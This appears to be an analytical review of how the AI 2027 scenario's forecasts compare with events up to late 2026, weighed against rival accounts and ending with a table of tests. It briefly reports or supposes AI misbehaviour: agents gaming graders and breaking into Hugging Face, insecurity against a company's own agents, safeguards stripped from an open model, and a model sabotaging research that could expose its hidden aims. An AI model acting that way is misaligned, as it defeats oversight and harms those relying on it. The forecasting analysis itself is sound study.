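The team says most of its qualitative predictions were on pace. AI agents were impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and slow to become popular with ordinary users, while coding agents changed how programmers worked. However, some of the correct statements were easy to make. The team concedes that its account of how companies train their models was already true when it was published.

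The misses are more informative, because several concern the race. The story puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the team later estimated the real lead at zero to two months. In the story, the Chinese government pools its companies' research in mid-2026, but the team found no sign of this. The story's six-month gap between the two countries was fairly close to the actual gap of about seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenBrain also reaches security level SL3 by mid-2026. The team doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI deserves that rating, since neither was secure against its own AI agents, which would make them more vulnerable to theft than OpenBrain is in the story.

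### Checks by other people

An independent review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found the predictions for the same mid-2025 benchmarks remarkably close. A score on a computer-use test beat the August forecast about a month late. For SWE-bench Verified, the review lists Claude Opus 4.1 at 80% in August, while the team's own grading uses 74.5%. The higher figure probably comes from runs with extra computing power, which developers often report separately. Using 80% raises the grade from 19% to 62% (8/13), but a fair comparison would need a starting score from the same kind of run.

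Other forecasters were also too optimistic about SWE-bench. Respondents to a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gave a median forecast of 88% for the best score by the end of 2025, and the actual best was 80.9%. They were almost exactly right about RE-Bench, the set of research engineering tasks, with a forecast of 1.1 and a result of 1.13. They underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. *AI 2027* therefore did roughly as well over its first nine months as a broad group of informed people, many of whom did not expect a takeoff in 2027.

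In *AI 2027, 6 Months Later* (2025), FutureSearch checked whether the companies were behaving as the scenario requires. FutureSearch is only partly an outsider, because it contributed to the original timelines forecast, but it had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. It concluded that only Anthropic had clearly concentrated on speeding up its own research. OpenAI had moved towards consumer products such as its Sora video app. FutureSearch took this as support for its view that commercial success might distract companies from the race to AGI.

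That reading was reasonable in October 2025, but later events count against it. By September 2026, OpenAI was announcing an automated research intern and a date for an automated researcher. Commercial success seems to have funded automated research more than it distracted from it. A summary of the review adds that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made the company unlikely to drive an unchecked takeoff, but four months after the review, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

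### Behind the story and ahead of it

In November 2026 the team said that events were no longer behind the story in at least one respect. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimates for Anthropic to calculate that AI was already speeding up progress as much as it does in *AI 2027* in April 2027, five months later. This seems to contradict the figure of 75%. November 2026 is 19 months after the story begins, so at 75% of the story's pace the world should have reached only its June 2026.

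The two figures measure different things. The 75% is an average speed since April 2025 across many quantities, most of them public and industry-wide. The five months describe a single quantity at one company at one moment. That quantity scored 17% in February, when the team had little to go on except surveys and its own judgement.

The size of the lead depends on how we convert an overall speed-up of 1.7 into the story's research progress multiplier. If algorithms supply half of all progress, the multiplier is 2.4. OpenBrain passes that level around the end of 2026, as Agent-2 replaces Agent-1, so by this simple conversion Anthropic was only two or three months ahead of the story in October. Zvi's estimate of "several months" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

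In the scenario, OpenBrain's research is so fast by April 2027 because it has an AI that codes better than any human, but Anthropic seems to have got a comparable speed-up without one. AI may be more useful at a lower level of ability than assumed in the scenario. Redwood Research reached a similar view in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* and expects faster progress this year as a result. Alternatively, METR's estimate may be too high, or too much of the speed-up may be credited to AI.

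The ordinary grades should help decide between these accounts. If Anthropic really has doubled its pace and its rivals do the same, benchmarks and revenue should soon start to catch up with the scenario. If those grades are still near 75% at the end of 2027, and no deliberate slowdown explains it, the acceleration was either temporary or confined to what Anthropic's index measures.

### AI as a normal technology

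The best-known rival to *AI 2027* appeared in the same month. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt those products, each of which has its own speed limit. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners rebuilt their plants and reorganised the work. In medicine or transport, adoption has to be slow because mistakes are dangerous and developers find many of them only through use.

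They therefore predict that the economic transformation will take decades, and that more and more human work will consist of directing and supervising AI. They also doubt that intelligence alone can achieve much in a world full of chance. They predict, for example, that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

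There is already some evidence against the prediction about persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI beat debate champions at changing minds and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. This doesn't refute the prediction, because giving to charity isn't clearly against the giver's interests, but it makes a low ceiling on persuasion less plausible.

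The adoption figures fit their account better. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that rate, half of firms would be using AI by about 2031. Large companies are moving faster. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

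The most informative figures come from software, where AI is strongest. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Something other than writing code, such as deciding what to build or testing it, evidently limits releases. If 2.8 times the activity yields 1.3 times the releases, and research responds to code in the same way, then Anthropic's eightfold increase in code would make its researchers about 1.7 times as productive. Kwa's simplest calculation put the productivity gain at 2.8 times. Research inside an AI company may respond differently, but the comparison shows how much his result depends on the assumption that coding used to be half the job.

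The evidence from revenue points the other way. In *AI 2027*, the leading company earns $55 billion a year by the end of 2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic had already passed $65 billion by the end of July. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued in reply to Newman that customers wouldn't pay such sums if they got nothing useful in return. Newman answered on Second Thoughts that revenue was astonishingly high for so young a technology but low for models with such high benchmark scores. Both observations seem right, and they suggest that AI is spreading quickly but that its test scores exaggerate how much ordinary work it can take over.

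Slow adoption elsewhere would not stop a takeoff, though. In *AI 2027* the decisive work happens inside one company, whose staff build the tools, understand them and start using them the same day, without the years a hospital needs to approve a new system. Low adoption figures for American firms are therefore weak evidence about the feedback loop. They are stronger evidence against the scenario's later stage, in which robot factories multiply within a year or so of superintelligence.

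### A plateau

In the "Plateau" storyline from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), takeoff fails at an earlier step because AI itself stops improving much. CFG imagines that by the end of 2026, developers have used up the good text on the internet, and artificial data is expensive and disappointing. Agents still lose track of long tasks. They also learn to trick the programs that grade them, and each new subject needs its own grader, so what they learn in one doesn't carry over well to others. Investors lose interest. Early in 2027, the leading company gambles on one last training run, with five times as much computing power as any public model.

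The stagnation storyline has two endings. In one, the gamble on a single training run fails, AI shares crash, and people spend the following years getting good use out of small, cheap models. In the other, the training run restarts progress, and a rival releases an open-weight model of similar ability four months later. Hackers remove that model's safeguards, and a wave of automated attacks follows.

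Some of its details were accurate. Programmers do use coding agents routinely, and agents trying to fool a grader broke into Hugging Face. But the central prediction did not come true on the original dates. Progress had not levelled off by late 2026, and METR found no sign that a shortage of data would stop it within a year. Funding had not run out either. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) describes an industry that has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on computing infrastructure.

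The mechanism could still operate later. If models improve mainly where a program can check the answer, progress could level off once developers run out of subjects that are easy to check. Nothing observed so far rules out a plateau in 2028.

### What a short timeline needs

In Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, Newman names four things that would have to be true for the *AI 2027* scenario to happen on time.

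AI has to speed up its own development by a factor of about 2,500 by the time superintelligence arrives. In Newman's example of how this might happen, the AI could be ten times better at choosing experiments, learn five times as much from each one, avoid the bugs that ruin half of them, and use a twenty-fifth of the computing power (10 × 5 × 2 × 25 = 2,500). Each of these would be a remarkable achievement. A speed-up of 1.7 is a start, but it is little evidence of whether the other gains are possible.

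AI also has to become well-rounded. Lifland argues that large coding projects already teach vaguer skills, such as noticing that an approach isn't working, and that these will carry over to other jobs. So far they have carried over unevenly. Redwood Research estimates that when results are easy and cheap to check, models can handle tasks about 20 times as long as they can on METR's tasks, though it had expected a factor of about four. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, models can handle only a half to a third of the length they can on METR's. They can therefore handle tasks perhaps 40 to 60 times as long on the work that is easiest to check as on ordinary work.

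Some evidence points the other way. In August the AI Futures Project reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a group that tests models' research taste, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research. But the tests used questions with checkable answers, where models tend to do best.

Newman next argues that the scenario requires all this to happen inside the laboratory. He gives the example of Waymo, which has improved its driverless cars for years by watching them on real roads. When the company rented a car park in San Francisco, the waiting cars honked at one another at night and kept the neighbours awake, which nobody on the team had foreseen. *AI 2027* leaves no time for such discoveries. An AI has to become superhuman at biology with little help from biologists, and at business strategy without running a business. Newman's argument overlaps with Narayanan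 and Kapoor's on this point, which remains the least tested of the four. The need for real-world experience is less of an obstacle in AI research than in other subjects, because a company can run real experiments on AI in its own datacentres. But it could easily delay the step from a superhuman researcher to AI that outperforms experts at everything.

Finally, people have to start the process themselves. *AI 2027* predicts that a superhuman coder would make research five times as fast. Newman points out that automating 80% of an engineer's work is not nearly enough for this, because under Amdahl's law it would make the engineer at most five times as fast, and research also needs chips. AI would have to take over more than 80% of the work, or improve the choice of experiments, before it could help much with its own development. METR's findings have weakened this objection, since Anthropic's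 research seems to have sped up substantially while people were still doing much of it.

Newman also says there must be few unpleasant surprises, since complicated plans usually take longer than expected. The team's history only partly supports him. In 2025 the team moved its forecasts later, but the largest surprise of 2026 was that AI was helping more than was likely under any of its models.

### Where the accounts come apart

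These accounts predict much the same things until AI can do nearly everything a person can. In a later essay, Newman first wrote that they do not diverge at all before then, but after Lifland objected, he changed this to say that they do not diverge much. The change matters because if the accounts did not diverge at all, nobody could learn which is right until it was too late to be useful.

Some published predictions do diverge. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that at the end of 2027 AI will still not outperform most programmers or AI researchers, or substantially speed up software projects. It singles out *AI 2027*'s claim that by July 2027 developers will make games of 2025 quality in a month. When it appeared, an *AI 2027* author replied that, in his median case, he agreed with most of its predictions. The team's November forecast leaves much less room for agreement. A superhuman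 AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 would directly contradict the prediction about researchers.

The price of computing is another useful sign, and companies can't hide it. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost about $2 an hour in spring 2026, and that one chip can run about ten copies of a model like GPT-5. If each copy could replace an office worker, companies would bid the rent up towards what such workers earn, perhaps $50 an hour. Rents had normally fallen by about 30% a year, but they had just risen by 30% in four months. A chip shortage would also raise rents, so rising rents need to be compared with chip production.

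Most of the better tests need access to what happens inside AI companies. As Mother Jones points out, outside evaluators get this access only when a company agrees, and critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it depends on. Bank examiners work under much stricter standards of independence.

Deliberate slowdowns would also complicate the results, because slow progress during a long pause would not count against the team's forecasts. The observations below cover the period up to late 2028 and, except for those about racing, assume that companies continue at full speed.

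| Part of the scenario | Would support it | Would undercut it | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Agents working alone finish randomly chosen month-long projects at an AI company as reliably as its engineers | Agents pass month-long benchmark tasks, but people still have to rescue most real projects that take a week | METR, with access to companies' internal work |
| Research taste | With equal computing power, experiments chosen by AI improve a model more than experiments chosen by the company's best researchers | The researchers' choices keep winning by the same margin while AI gets much better at coding | AI companies, with P-Zero Research or another outside group judging the results blind |
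| Feedback loop | Progress keeps accelerating for a year at a company whose chips and staff grow no faster than before | Progress returns to its 2024–2025 pace although AI does a growing share of the research | METR inside several companies, and Epoch AI from public scores |
| Catching up by followers | A rival matches a leader's unreleased model within four months of the end of its training | On private tests, the best follower's lag grows to more than a year | Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute, with access to unreleased models |
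| Racing | A company keeps using a model that its own safety staff want to withdraw, and its records give a rival's progress as the reason | A leading company stops for several months on ambiguous evidence while a rival is close behind | Evaluators working inside the companies, or government investigators |
| Loss of control | A model pursues the same hidden aim in many unrelated tasks, with no score at stake, and sabotages research that could expose it | Retraining without particular data removes the misbehaviour, including in situations the model can't recognise as tests | METR, Redwood Research or the UK AI Security Institute, with access to models and training data |
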